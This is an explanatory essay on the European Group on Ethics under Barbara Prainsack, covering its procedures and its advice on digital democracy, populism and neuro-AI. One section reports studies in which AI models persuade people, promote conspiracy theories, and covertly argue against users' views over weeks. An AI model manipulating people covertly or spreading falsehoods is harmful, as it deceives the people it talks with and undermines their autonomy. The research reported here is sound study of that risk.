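# Barbara Prainsack and the European Group on Ethics: Advice to the EU on Democracy, Digital Technology and AI

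## The European Group on Ethics and the role of its chair

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) is an independent body of up to 15 experts that advises the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, on the ethical questions that science and technology raise. Its members come from law, philosophy, ethics and the natural and social sciences. They write reports with recommendations, which the Commission does not have to follow. In April 2022 the group elected Barbara Prainsack, a professor of political science at the University of Vienna, as its chair. Under Prainsack it has advised on digital platforms, disinformation, authoritarian populism and artificial intelligence (AI), whereas its first members focused on biotechnology.

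### Origin and place in the Commission

The Commission set up the group's predecessor, a panel of advisers on the ethics of biotechnology, on 20 November 1991. On 16 December 1997 it replaced that panel with the EGE and widened the remit to every area of science and technology. Each mandate then lasted about five years, until the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021) renewed it indefinitely. That decision, as amended in 2024, still governs the group. Markus Frischhut, a professor of EU law in Innsbruck, compared it with its predecessor on a law blog in April 2021. He considered the indefinite period a real novelty but thought a later Commission President could undo it.

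The group has advised on a wider range of subjects as its remit has grown. Prainsack's 2024 slides, *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, list past advice on patents for inventions involving human stem cells, animal cloning for food, umbilical cord blood banks and doping in sport. They also list surveillance technology, the future of work and democracy.

The group has also moved within the Commission. From 2000, Frischhut recounts, it belonged to the Bureau of European Policy Advisers, which reported directly to the Commission President. Under the 2016 mandate it moved to the Directorate-General for Research and Innovation, the department for research policy. Frischhut considers the move sensible given the subject matter, but also something of a downgrading. Formally, the group still reports to the President and the whole college of commissioners, according to the European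 Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members*, which opened the search for the 2022 group.

The Commission and people it selects handle every stage of appointments to the group. The responsible department publishes an open call. The research commissioner selects a committee of three, which assesses the applicants and makes a recommendation to the commissioner. The commissioner then proposes names to the Commission President, who appoints the members. Members serve in a personal capacity for at most three terms of up to three years each, and must declare their interests when they apply. Frischhut connects the emphasis on personal capacity with criticism in 2005 that some members were too close to the Catholic Church.

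Until 2024 the work was unpaid apart from expenses. The European Commission's *Decisión (UE) 2024/1997 de la Comisión* (2024) introduced an allowance of €450 for a full day. It also capped the days the Commission may request each year at 40 for an ordinary member and 60 for the chair and vice-chairs. A chair who works 60 full days would receive €27,000 a year. The stated reason was that the group's advice had come to cover more fields and grown more complex. The same amendment cut the required number of meetings from at least six a year to between four and six, and allowed the group to hold them online.

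The Commission picks the group's members, pays them and employs its secretariat, which raises the question of how independent the group can be. The Commission also has a say over subjects. The group may take up a topic on its own initiative only if the responsible department agrees, a wording that Frischhut remarks "might sound like a veto right", though he allows that it may not have caused much trouble so far. When the Commission asks for advice, it sets the deadline and the terms of the request. These powers apply at the start of the process. The 2021 decision gives the Commission no power to rewrite or withhold an Opinion that the group has adopted, and it requires publication "forthwith".

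### Opinions and Statements

The group gives its advice mainly as Opinions and Statements. The European Commission's 2021 decision requires an Opinion to start from an overview of the science and technology concerned, analyse the ethical issues thoroughly and end with recommendations. The group issues a short Statement when policymakers need advice sooner than it could finish an Opinion, and may follow it with a full Opinion if the subject requires one.

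Opinions and Statements are also distributed differently. Every Opinion goes to the Commission President and then, after adoption, to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The decision requires only that a Statement be published on the group's website. This difference may matter little in practice, since members of Parliament can read the website, and Prainsack's slides describe the group as advising all three institutions. Still, much of the group's later work on AI takes the form of Statements and so follows the lighter procedure.

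Neither form is binding. The Commission must inform its relevant departments of the recommendations, but the decision does not oblige it to reply, to give reasons for a refusal or to say later what became of the advice. Parliament and the Council have no such obligations either. They cannot commission work from the group directly, but the Commission may pass on to the group issues that they consider of major ethical importance. The 2016 mandate required a report on the group's activities, for which the chair was responsible, but Frischhut notes that the 2021 text dropped this requirement.

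A public round table used to accompany each Opinion. Since July 2024 the Commission has been able to hold one on any question the group is working on, whenever it seems useful and feasible.

### What a chair controls

The members elect a chair and one or two deputies from among themselves by simple majority. The Commission President chooses the members but has no formal part in choosing the chair. Frischhut notes that the post was titled "president" in the second mandate and has gone back to "chairperson" in every later one. The change makes little legal difference, though Frischhut thinks its symbolism should not be underestimated.

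The chair has some influence over the agenda. When the group wants to work on a subject of its own choosing, it makes the request through the chair. The Commission department that runs the secretariat has to organise the work in close cooperation with the chair, who is also responsible for the minutes that the secretariat drafts. The chair also speaks for the group at conferences and in interviews, which is probably the most visible part of the role.

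The chair has much less power over the text of the group's Opinions and Statements. The group adopts these by consensus where it can. If there is a vote, a simple majority of the members decides, and the 2021 decision gives the chair no casting vote. Members who vote against or abstain, including the chair, may attach a minority opinion under their own names.

Readers usually cannot find out what Prainsack personally contributed to a given passage, because the discussions are confidential unless a majority and the Commission department agree to open them. If a published text has no minority opinion, no member used the right to dissent in writing, but the members may have been enthusiastic about the text or may have accepted a compromise that nobody much liked. The Opinions and Statements are therefore evidence of what 15 people could agree on. Prainsack's own views have to be found in what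 Prainsack has said or written alone.

### Prainsack's background and terms of office

Prainsack came to the chair from the study of medicine and society. Academia Europaea's July 2019 biography, *Barbara Prainsack*, lists professorships at the University of Vienna and, in global health and social medicine, at King's College London. In Vienna, Prainsack directed the Centre for the Study of Contemporary Solidarity. Prainsack's research dealt with the regulation and ethics of biomedicine, particularly personalised medicine (which uses detailed data about individual patients to fit treatment to them), citizens' role in science, and solidarity in health care. Prainsack also sat on Austria's national bioethics committee and, in 2011 and 2012, led a study of personalised medicine for the European Science Foundation with Stephen Holgate and Aarno Palotie.

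That background is some distance from platform regulation, but someone who studies personalised medicine has to ask who holds the data, who profits from them and what people owe one another when they share them. The same questions come up in the group's advice on digital technology. The chair should not get sole credit for this overlap, since the members also included Tamar Sharon and Jeroen van den Hoven, both philosophers of technology.

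Prainsack was reappointed to the EGE in January 2022, according to Academia Europaea's *MAEs continue to serve on the European Group on Ethics* (2022). The Commission announced all 15 members on 26 January. The University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack is the new Chair Elect* describes Prainsack as a new member that month, but the 2019 biography already mentions membership of the EGE. Prainsack had thus served in the previous group, whose 15 members the then Commission President, Jean-Claude Juncker, appointed in March 2017, according to the European Commission's *President Juncker and Commissioner Moedas Appoint New EGE to advise Commission* (2017).

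The new group held its first meeting and adopted its rules of procedure on 23 February 2022, according to EU Monitor's *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, which draws on the Commission's register of expert groups. The University of Vienna reports that the group elected Prainsack chair in April. Prainsack cannot have been chair from 2021, as some accounts say, because the Commission did not appoint the group that held the election until January 2022. Those accounts may have taken the year from the group's legal mandate, which dates from 2021.

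The vice-chairs were Maria do Céu Patrão Neves and Nils-Eric Sahlin, and the term ran from 2022 to 2025. The University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen extended Prainsack's membership by three years in February 2025, and it calls Prainsack the current chair. The extension applied only to membership, and each election as chair lasts at most one term, so the group had to elect a chair again.

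Prainsack was apparently still chair in late 2026. In October of that year, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Contact us* page showed portraits of 11 members, all from the 2022 group. Prainsack came first, then Patrão Neves and Sahlin, then the other eight in alphabetical order. The portraits carry no titles, but this order fits a chair, two vice-chairs and the remaining members. The Mechanism's *From Ethical Analysis to Policy Impact*, from 25 November 2026, confirms that Sahlin was still vice-chair.

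### The inherited agenda and the first advice on crises

AI was on the group's agenda well before Prainsack led it. In its March 2018 Statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems, the group called for a common ethical and legal framework and proposed nine principles for it, beginning with human dignity. It issued an Opinion on the future of work the same year. In 2020 it published joint advice on pandemics with the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, the Commission's panel of senior scientists, and in March 2021 it issued its thirty-second Opinion, on genome editing.

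In June 2021 the outgoing group also issued a broader Statement, *Values for the Future*, on the role of ethics in European and global governance. CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, quotes a call from the group that year for ethics rooted in "comprehensive and pluralistic thinking" and supported by sound science, critical analysis and open public debate. This gives ethics a broader role than checking new technologies against a list of principles. Prainsack was a member at the time and had therefore contributed to this programme before taking it over as chair.

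The first advice from the new term on Prainsack's 2024 list is *Values in Times of Crisis*, a Statement of November 2022 on strategic crisis management in the EU. That month Prainsack was also the guest on an episode of the Science for Policy podcast, which covers scientific advice to governments. According to the producers' notes to the episode, *Barbara Prainsack on ethics advice in a crisis* (2022), crises have become more numerous, more widespread and more entangled, and politicians who must take life-and-death decisions under pressure could use help from ethicists as well as scientists. The notes do not specify what an ethicist would contribute.

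According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's summary of a webinar in November 2026, Sahlin held that values are present in all policy advice, whether or not anyone mentions them, and that the ethicist's job is to make them explicit. Sahlin also held that good advice begins by asking policymakers precisely what they need, and recommended a "humble Socratic approach" in which advisers admit uncertainty and gaps in their knowledge. On this view, an ethicist in a pandemic would spell out whose interests a school closure serves, whom it burdens and which value judgement the minister is about to make, rather than announce whether schools should close. This approach sits uneasily with the legal requirement that the group's Opinions contain recommendations, since a recommendation is an answer of a sort. The two are easier to reconcile if the group states the value assumptions behind each recommendation,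 so that policymakers know what it rests on when they decide whether to reject it.

### The Ethics Advice Mechanism

Prainsack's 2024 slides describe an arrangement with "two pillars", the group and its secretariat. The secretariat, a team of Commission staff in the research department, connected the group with the EU institutions, organised expert hearings, prepared briefings on existing policy and coordinated the drafting. The group produced the 2023 opinion on democracy and its 2024 statement on populism this way.

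The Ethics Advice Mechanism now has a third part, a project called Support for the Activities of the European Group on Ethics by European Academia and Ethics Bodies (SAEGE), which gathers knowledge for the group. According to CORDIS's *Support for the Activities of the European Group on Ethics*, the project may last up to four years, the EU pays all of its costs, and the Commission awarded the grant without a competition to a beneficiary it had already identified.

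A piece of advice now passes through five stages, which the Ethics Advice Mechanism lays out on its website:

1. The mechanism receives a request, or the group starts work on its own initiative.
2. The secretariat works out with colleagues exactly what the advice should cover.
3. SAEGE collects knowledge and analysis, for instance through literature reviews, expert consultations and workshops with interested parties.
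4. The group weighs this material, drafts the text, takes feedback and settles the recommendations.
5. The mechanism delivers the advice and follows it into policy.

The terms clearly separate the third stage from the fourth. SAEGE may set out options and conclusions that follow from the evidence, but according to CORDIS it is explicitly barred from recommending policy, which remains the group's job. This separation is sensible but hard to maintain perfectly, because whoever chooses which options to describe has already narrowed the choice. The group's members can still ask for more options, and they don't have to choose from SAEGE's list.

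SAEGE is also building a network of ethics bodies around the group and scans for problems that may become urgent, using tools such as social media trend analysis. It published its first scan in October 2026, and two days after the announcement the group issued a statement about the scanning. SAEGE must monitor and report on the impact and uptake of the group's work, a task that the 2021 decision had not assigned to anyone.

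## The 2023 opinion on democracy in the digital age

Commission President von der Leyen asked the group for this opinion by letter in February 2023. In *Digital technologies and democracy* (2023), a November interview with the European Science-Media Hub, Prainsack recalled that von der Leyen had stressed three subjects: online platforms, better civic spaces and citizen participation, and ways to curb misinformation while protecting fundamental rights. The group had started collecting material before her letter, and in October 2022 it heard from Commission officials about research funding for democracy.

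The Commission also ordered a literature review through SAPEA, a consortium of academies that reviews evidence for EU policymakers. A team coordinated from Cardiff carried out a rapid review. According to the Academia Europaea Cardiff Knowledge Hub's *Democracy in the digital age* (2023), it indicated some of the work in a very large field. Such a review cannot resolve conflicting findings, which are common in studies of social media.

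On 29 March 2023 the group held its public round table. According to the programme, the European Commission's *Democracy in the digital age* (2023), the event would bring together academics, civil society and industry, but none of the six invited speakers represented a company. They came from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, three universities, the digital rights organisation EDRi and the association Civil Society Europe. The Commission planned to use the group's advice in revising its 2020 European Democracy Action Plan, which covers elections, media freedom and disinformation, and in preparing a package of measures to defend democracy.

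All 15 members wrote and adopted *Democracy in the digital age* (Biller-Andorno, Patrão Neves and colleagues, 2023), and none attached a minority opinion. It is dated 20 June 2023, the day Prainsack delivered it to Dubravka Šuica, the Commission's vice-president for democracy and demography. The University of Vienna's *Chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies* (2023) gives the publication date as 21 June.

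### Thick democracy

The group starts from what it calls a "thick" conception of democracy. On a thin view, a country is democratic if it holds free elections and offers a few other ways to take part in government. The thick view also requires fundamental rights, values such as justice, equality and solidarity, and social conditions that allow people to live as equals, including health care, education and housing for all. Following the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, the group sees majority rule as a means of ensuring that as few people as possible live under a government they did not elect. Majority rule is therefore incomplete without protection for minorities.

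Under this definition, the group can treat a company's control of hospital software as a problem for democracy even where every election is fair. Critics are most likely to resist this step. The thick definition implies that someone who accepts elections, courts and minority rights but believes that markets provide housing well has misunderstood democracy. Many people would say that this person has taken one side in an ordinary policy dispute. The group concedes that democratic values do not necessarily clash with market logic, but it still wants basic needs kept off the market. It does not discuss what should happen if a majority votes otherwise.

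### Platforms, privacy and automated decisions

The group uses "harmful information" to mean misinformation, disinformation and other misleading information. It explains the damage using Jürgen Habermas's idea of the public sphere, where people debate as citizens, free of coercion, and keep a check on the state. The group accepts the criticism that this ideal ignores the lives of marginalised people, but still finds it useful as a standard. Much public debate now takes place on platforms that earn more the longer people stay, and outrageous lies keep many people there. The owners of most platforms therefore profit from division. Their algorithms also sort users by behaviour and send them tailored material, which in the group's view splits the public into ever smaller circles of like-minded people.

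The group doubts that removing bad content can solve this. Software is poor at interpreting language in context, and companies outsource human moderation to precarious workers in Africa and Southeast Asia. The group also warns that well-meaning efforts to silence dissenting voices in a crisis can damage democracy, and it asks for an ethics framework to govern them. Such a framework would be a sensible check, because the group's own label "otherwise misleading" could cover a fair amount of ordinary political speech.

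Biller-Andorno and colleagues follow the legal scholar Julie Cohen in describing privacy as the "breathing room" that people need to develop themselves. People change how they behave when they know they are being watched, even if nobody misuses the data. Asking each person for consent does little to protect privacy. Many people cannot understand the notices, and those who refuse may lose access to services they need, sometimes even health care. Clearer notices would solve only the first problem. The group concludes that consent now serves more to release the company collecting the data from responsibility.

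Automated decisions can do more direct harm, because systems trained on past data reproduce the prejudices in that data. The group's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A fraud-detection algorithm wrongly singled out parents with dual nationality, often from migrant backgrounds, and the authorities demanded immediate repayment of large sums. Some families lost their homes, and some children went into care. The group also points to discrimination with no identifiable victim. If nobody from a certain part of the population responds to a job advertisement, there may be no one who can go to court, and the laws of many member states then offer no protection.

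The opinion discusses large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, only briefly. The group wrote this passage within months of ChatGPT's release and called the technology's spread a "social experiment of extraordinary scale". It feared abundant new misinformation, biased content, privacy breaches and environmental harm. It was also troubled that a system with no intentions or accountability could so convincingly appear to tell the truth. It asked for a wide public debate on whether such systems are desirable at all. That request came rather late, since the group itself described educators, journalists and coders already scrambling to write guidelines for their use.

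### Technology companies in public services

The most original part of the opinion concerns technology companies that move into health, education and public administration. It relies on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Walzer divides society into spheres such as the economy, politics, welfare and education, each with its own defining good. Some inequality within a sphere is acceptable, so entrepreneurs may be richer than other people, and the chronically ill may receive more health care. Injustice begins when an advantage crosses from one sphere into another, as when the rich buy votes or when politicians secure better schooling for their children. If enough advantages cross over, some people come to dominate the rest.

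The group describes a "sphere transgression" as a company using an advantage won in one area, such as software, to gain power in another, such as health. The company may lack expertise in the new field, and it does not answer to the public as a hospital or ministry does. The idea comes largely from the group's members. The opinion cites two 2021 articles by Tamar Sharon on technology companies in health and a 1997 paper by Jeroen van den Hoven.

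Walzer's test is harder to apply to a company than to a rich voter. A firm that wins a hospital contract because its product does the work best has arguably earned its place in the sphere of health. To call this a transgression, one has to show that the firm won with data, money or market power from outside that sphere. The group describes technology firms as holding near-monopolies in collecting and analysing data, which makes the claim plausible in general, but each contract would still need to be assessed separately.

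Biller-Andorno and colleagues name four risks: harm to privacy, poor returns for the public sector, private influence over what gets researched, and dependence on private infrastructure. They call privacy harm "the tip of the iceberg", partly because EU law already deals with it fairly well and partly because many companies entering public services do not need to sell data. Apple's ResearchKit, for instance, lets clinicians run studies on iPhones without any data passing through Apple, which benefits when more clinicians use its software and phones.

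The work of DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, with Britain's National Health Service (NHS) illustrates the first two risks. An agreement with three hospitals gave DeepMind identifiable data on 1.6 million patients without their explicit consent, and the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the agreement breached data protection law. DeepMind used patient data to develop an app that helps staff spot patients at risk of acute kidney disease. The hospitals could use the app free for five years, after which DeepMind could set a price. Stricter privacy compliance would have dealt with the first problem but not the second, because a hospital that shares its data lawfully may still have to pay for a product made with them. The group does not say what any hospital later paid, so the case shows only that DeepMind was free to charge a high price.

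Better contracts can help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the NHS agreed with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir and the start-up Faculty to build a shared data store. The original terms granted the companies intellectual property rights and allowed them to profit from access to NHS data. The campaign group Foxglove exposed these terms through a freedom of information request, and the parties then amended them. The European Group on Ethics' call for tougher contracts therefore looks reasonable, although in this case the terms improved only after outsiders had seen them.

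Prainsack's research is most visible in the opinion's proposal that the public should share in the commercial benefits of data use. The opinion cites a 2022 white paper on "data solidarity" by Prainsack and four co-authors in support of this proposal.

The group cites Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as an example of private influence over research. Brin carries a gene linked to Parkinson's disease and has given more than $1 billion for research on it. The group agrees that the disease deserves attention but wants public deliberation to set research priorities. It also mentions technology executives' investments in life extension, which fit its worry better, because Brin's money takes nothing from other patients unless it draws scientists away from work on their diseases.

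Infrastructural dependence is a public service's reliance on privately owned computing systems that it cannot easily replace or control. The group borrows a distinction from the researchers Gürses and Dobbe between common infrastructure, such as water and railways, and computational infrastructure, such as data centres, networks and mobile devices. Common infrastructure increasingly runs on computational infrastructure. A school or hospital that buys one product often has to take on the supplier's whole range, from the cloud service to the operating system, while public funding and expertise decline. Switching suppliers then becomes harder every year. The opinion wrongly names Amazon as the owner of Azure, which is Microsoft's cloud service, but the argument still holds because both companies run large clouds.

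The contact-tracing interface that Apple and Google built in 2020 shows that this dependence can grow even when a company handles personal data well. Governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone infected with COVID-19, and Apple and Google offered a common interface for them. It stored data in a decentralised way, as leading European privacy experts had recommended, and data protection bodies applauded it. Many countries adopted the interface, and some redesigned apps they were already building. They had little choice, since nearly every smartphone runs on one of the two companies' operating systems. The group adopts Sharon's phrase to describe the risk that policymakers will be "blind-sided by privacy".

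Users got the privacy that the experts had asked for, which a government's own design might not have given them. But the group objected that two companies, which voters could not remove, had decided the technical terms for part of public health policy.

### The seven recommendations

The group offers seven recommendations, alongside criticism of gaps and contradictions in EU digital law:

1. Adopt the wider understanding of democracy, including the social conditions that it depends on.
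2. Make democracy more inclusive through digital, ethical and legal education, more coherent regulation, and public investment in platforms that do not feed on polarisation, some of them publicly owned.
3. Support civil society organisations and protect their public role.
4. Protect and fund independent journalism, and set up an early warning mechanism through which journalists and civil society groups can report threats to democracy.
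5. Build democratic values into technology through binding rules and design, and consider a right to "non-datafication", so that people who decline to have their lives turned into data can still meet their basic needs.
6. Keep publicly funded innovation in the public sphere, protect basic needs from the market, and agree before any partnership with a technology company how to share the profits.
7. Make the fight against digital repression a more central part of EU diplomacy.

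Some of the seven recommendations are easier to act on than others. An official could draft a profit-sharing clause or an early warning mechanism right away, but would find it much harder to put a new understanding of democracy into a work programme. Civil Society Europe, whose coordinator had spoken at the round table, proposed the early warning mechanism. The group attaches no costs or deadlines to any of them.

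The design part of the fifth recommendation reflects van den Hoven's field, "design for values", in which engineers and the people affected translate a value into specific technical requirements. The text cites a 2020 paper on designing AI for human rights that van den Hoven wrote with Evgeni Aizenberg. It also gives a working example, PubHubs, a non-commercial network from Dutch universities where patient organisations, sports clubs and museums can run their own online communities. The network does not need to make money from personal data.

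Prainsack put some of the proposals more strongly in an interview with the European Science-Media Hub. The opinion proposes platforms that are publicly owned "in some cases", but Prainsack called for public investment in technologies and infrastructures that the people own and govern. Prainsack also said that regulation urgently needs to treat digital practices that create public value differently from those that do not, a distinction the seven recommendations make less plainly. Prainsack cautioned against blaming digital change alone for polarisation, isolation or the rise of autocracies. Prainsack praised the EU as a world leader in regulating digital technology and described the opinion as particularly well received.

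### The evidence on platforms and polarisation

The opinion is less careful about causes in places. The group writes that digital media "have not only created echo chambers and filter bubbles" but also polarised societies, and the recommendations repeat the point without qualification. Two of the opinion's own footnotes cite evidence that complicates this claim. One cites research linking digital media use to more participation in civic and political life, especially in emerging democracies and autocracies. The other cites studies suggesting that people who encounter opposing political opinions can lose interest in politics, in which case breaking up echo chambers could also reduce political interest. The group calls this a "seeming paradox" but does not discuss it further.

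Experiments on real platforms suggest that changing the feed has small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier tests on Facebook and Instagram in which researchers reduced reshared posts, showed fewer like-minded sources, removed political advertisements or restored chronological order. None of these changes affected polarisation. A later ten-day experiment on X, formerly Twitter, reduced polarisation by showing people less polarising content.

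Stray and colleagues ran a larger test around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Some participants kept their normal feeds, and the rest got one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding news from credible sources. Participants rated their feelings towards each party on a 100-point scale. The alternative feeds narrowed the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other by about 1.5 points, roughly as much as the gap had recently grown in two and a half years in the US. On the researchers' full polarisation index, the effect was only 0.03 standard deviations, and the feeds changed neither news knowledge nor support for political violence.

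These results support a weaker version of the group's claim: ranking affects hostility between parties, but only slightly. The conflict with profit also looks less strict than the group assumed, because people spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X. However, an experiment on individuals cannot test everything in the group's account, such as what politicians choose to post or how much advertising money newspapers lose to platforms. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed the feed for everyone. Their participants were also American and mostly leaned Democratic, so the figures may not apply to Europe's multiparty systems.

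### The evidence on AI persuasion

The group's fear that AI could become a powerful source of misinformation is better supported as a claim about what the technology can do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The models shifted people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

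The advantage apparently came from the volume of information. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accuracy mattered less than quantity, and listeners were largely unable to tell false claims from true ones. This raises doubts about the group's second recommendation, which relies heavily on teaching people to judge information for themselves, though the group also says that individuals cannot do this alone.

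In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. But instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

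It is much less clear that this ability changes politics. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom received a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21, but outside a study people can decline to have such a conversation. The experiment covered only one policy, and a 1-point shift might still matter in a very close vote.

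Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public, so the missing evidence is about whether such attempts succeed.

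Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that if both sides in a dispute use the same few models, the companies that build them can tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for. This danger does not depend on who runs the better campaign. Equal access would not remove the companies' power, just as a well-designed privacy standard did not remove Apple's and Google's power over contact tracing.

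## Later statements on populism, neurotechnology and advanced AI

### Authoritarian populism and public platforms

When Dubravka Šuica received the 2023 opinion, with the 2024 European Parliament elections approaching, she asked the group for further advice, this time on the rise of authoritarian populism in some member states and around the world. She also asked what a lively European civic space needs and what part a European identity could play in it. The group completed its answer, a Statement, in May 2024. All 15 members wrote and adopted it, with Prainsack as chair.

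*Defending democracy in Europe* (Biller-Andorno, Patrão Neves et al., 2024) starts from a widely used definition of populism as a "thin" ideology that sets "the people" against "the elites". Populism has little content of its own, so its effects depend on the ideology it accompanies. Emancipatory populists define the people by economic position, for instance as everyone without significant wealth, and campaign against business owners. Authoritarian populists usually define the people by ethnicity or birth, and attack elected leaders, independent media and civil society organisations as well as big business.

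The group accepts that emancipatory populism can strengthen democracy, and that even authoritarian populists can do some good in opposition if governments respond to the real grievances behind their support. Once in power, however, authoritarian populists weaken the checks on the executive. They often "bend" the legal order without openly breaching it, by following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

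The group concludes that authoritarian populism is incompatible with thick democracy. This is nearly true by definition, since thick democracy is pluralist and authoritarian populism rejects pluralism. The group also makes the bolder claim that only thick democracy can protect itself, because purely formal rules let a majority vote away the rights that give elections their meaning. But constitutional courts are also formal institutions, and they exist partly to prevent this. The group would probably reply that courts survive only while citizens care about them. That is plausible, but the group does not compare countries to test it.

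Most of the group's discussion of causes concerns austerity and the distance between citizens and political decisions, with only a small part given to digital media. The group writes that social media play "a key role" in strategies that turn fear and dissatisfaction against immigrants and minorities, and it mentions Brexit and Donald Trump's campaigns. It does not explain how social media produce this effect or cite a measurement of it.

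This is a marked change from the 2023 opinion, which blamed digital media for polarising societies. It is probably an improvement, given how little polarisation fell when researchers altered people's feeds. But the causes the group now stresses are also uncertain. The group concedes that it is unclear exactly how austerity leads to populism, and that research shows no straightforward link between populism and the EU's democratic deficit. It still wants the EU to address that deficit, partly because citizens deserve more influence whether or not this reduces populism.

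The group also doubts that technology can repair democracy. It welcomes online platforms where citizens deliberate, but it believes people stop voting because they have lost hope of influencing decisions, not because voting takes too much effort. A website that makes commenting easier will not help them much if the comments change nothing. The group's most convincing example is Ireland, which twice asked a citizens' assembly to deliberate on a constitutional question and then held a referendum, on marriage equality in 2015 and on abortion in 2018. Neither process depended on a digital platform, and the participants could see that their work led to a decision.

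A footnote cites mixed evidence on disillusionment. One study found that satisfaction with democracy had risen among Europeans of all ages, while others found a growing number of people, particularly the young, who are democrats in name only.

The group makes nine recommendations. In the third, which bears most directly on technology, it asks EU and national funders to support non-commercial public spaces, including deliberative platforms and social platforms "in public ownership or under democratic control". It does not specify a budget. For comparison, Biller-Andorno and colleagues note that Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, spent more than €200 million on over 70 projects about democracy and governance between 2021 and 2023. A social platform would need ongoing funding and would have to attract users away from commercial platforms.

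The group's account of populists in power is a good argument against public ownership of platforms. A government that can strip a court of its independence while respecting the letter of the law could do the same to the board of a public platform. It would then control a place where citizens organise against it. Democratic control might avoid this if it meant control by users or by a body that ministers cannot dismiss, but the group does not define the term. Elsewhere it recommends studying how authoritarian leaders repurpose law, and that study could usefully include the laws that set up public platforms.

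Another recommendation is that all researchers consider how their work could strengthen democracy, and that funders request an analysis of this in proposals and reports. The researchers would include engineers who design ranking systems or chatbots. This would take little effort, though applicants might come to treat it as a formality.

### Brain data and feedback loops

Neurotechnology consists of devices that record or alter activity in the brain and nervous system. Neurodata are the records of that activity, such as the electrical signals that sensors on the scalp pick up. By 2026, other reports had examined what neurotechnology and AI might do to privacy, mental integrity, autonomy and consumer protection. The group, apparently still chaired by Prainsack, addressed the infrastructure around the devices in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, a Statement of 8 September 2026.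 It considered this subject less developed and increasingly urgent.

The group defines advanced neuro-AI infrastructures as the integrated systems of hardware, software and practices through which organisations collect, process and reuse neurodata to create and run AI-powered neurotechnology. The term covers devices such as headsets, along with data pipelines, models, cloud services, business practices and institutional arrangements.

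Ordinary data processing can stop once a company has collected some data and drawn a conclusion from them. The systems that concern the group also act on the person and measure the result. Imagine a headset that comes with a learning app:

1. Sensors record signals from the student's brain.
2. A model estimates from the signals whether the student is paying attention.
3. The app changes the exercise, the sound or the reward.
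4. The sensors record how the student's brain responds.
5. The model uses the response to choose the next change.

Each pass through this loop can teach the system more about what works on this student. The group argues that such systems differ fundamentally from conventional digital ones because they could infer hidden mental states, adapt as the person reacts, personalise their influence and shape how the person thinks.

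Data protection deals with only part of this. Even if the headset's maker obtains clear consent, stores all data securely and never sells it, the company still decides whether the loop should maximise learning, time spent in the app or willingness to buy the next course. The group describes these infrastructures as embedded in political, economic and moral choices, and data protection rules do not determine who should make those choices. Schools that came to rely on the product could also face the infrastructural dependence that the group described in 2023. The group therefore asks for a systemic response across many areas of regulation.

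The group still has a case, although EU law already goes well beyond data. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban would cover the worst uses of a feedback loop, but it would not obviously cover an app that slowly makes a student fonder of one company's products. A practical drawback of the group's systemic approach is that when many regulators share a problem, each can reasonably expect another to deal with it.

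In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's text, the group acknowledges that many of the capabilities discussed "remain unevenly developed" across neurotechnologies and uses, and that some of its concerns are about cumulative effects that may arise as the technology advances. A device that can detect when a driver is drowsy, for example, may be far from able to detect what the driver thinks of a politician. The group wants governance to be proportionate to present capabilities and to plausible future developments.

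It makes sense to act early, because infrastructure is much easier to shape before hospitals and schools depend on it. But "plausible" is a loose standard that a regulator could use to justify strict rules for a capability that never arrives, and those rules might hold back devices that help patients now.

The group compares the potential of neuro-AI to that of large language models, which draw on and shape their users' language, thoughts, emotions and preferences. The evidence on chatbots gives this comparison mixed support. Chatbots can change opinions considerably in one open conversation, but covert persuasion over several weeks had very little effect. Access to brain signals might make a system more persuasive than text alone, but this needs to be measured before anyone bases policy on it.

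### The joint statement on advanced AI

The group published its most direct advice on AI on 16 November 2026, together with the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. According to the European Commission's *About the advisors*, these scientists work closely with SAPEA, a consortium that draws on more than 100 academies and societies and reviewed the evidence for the 2023 opinion. The two groups had advised together on pandemics in 2020, but the Commission still called a joint statement unusual.

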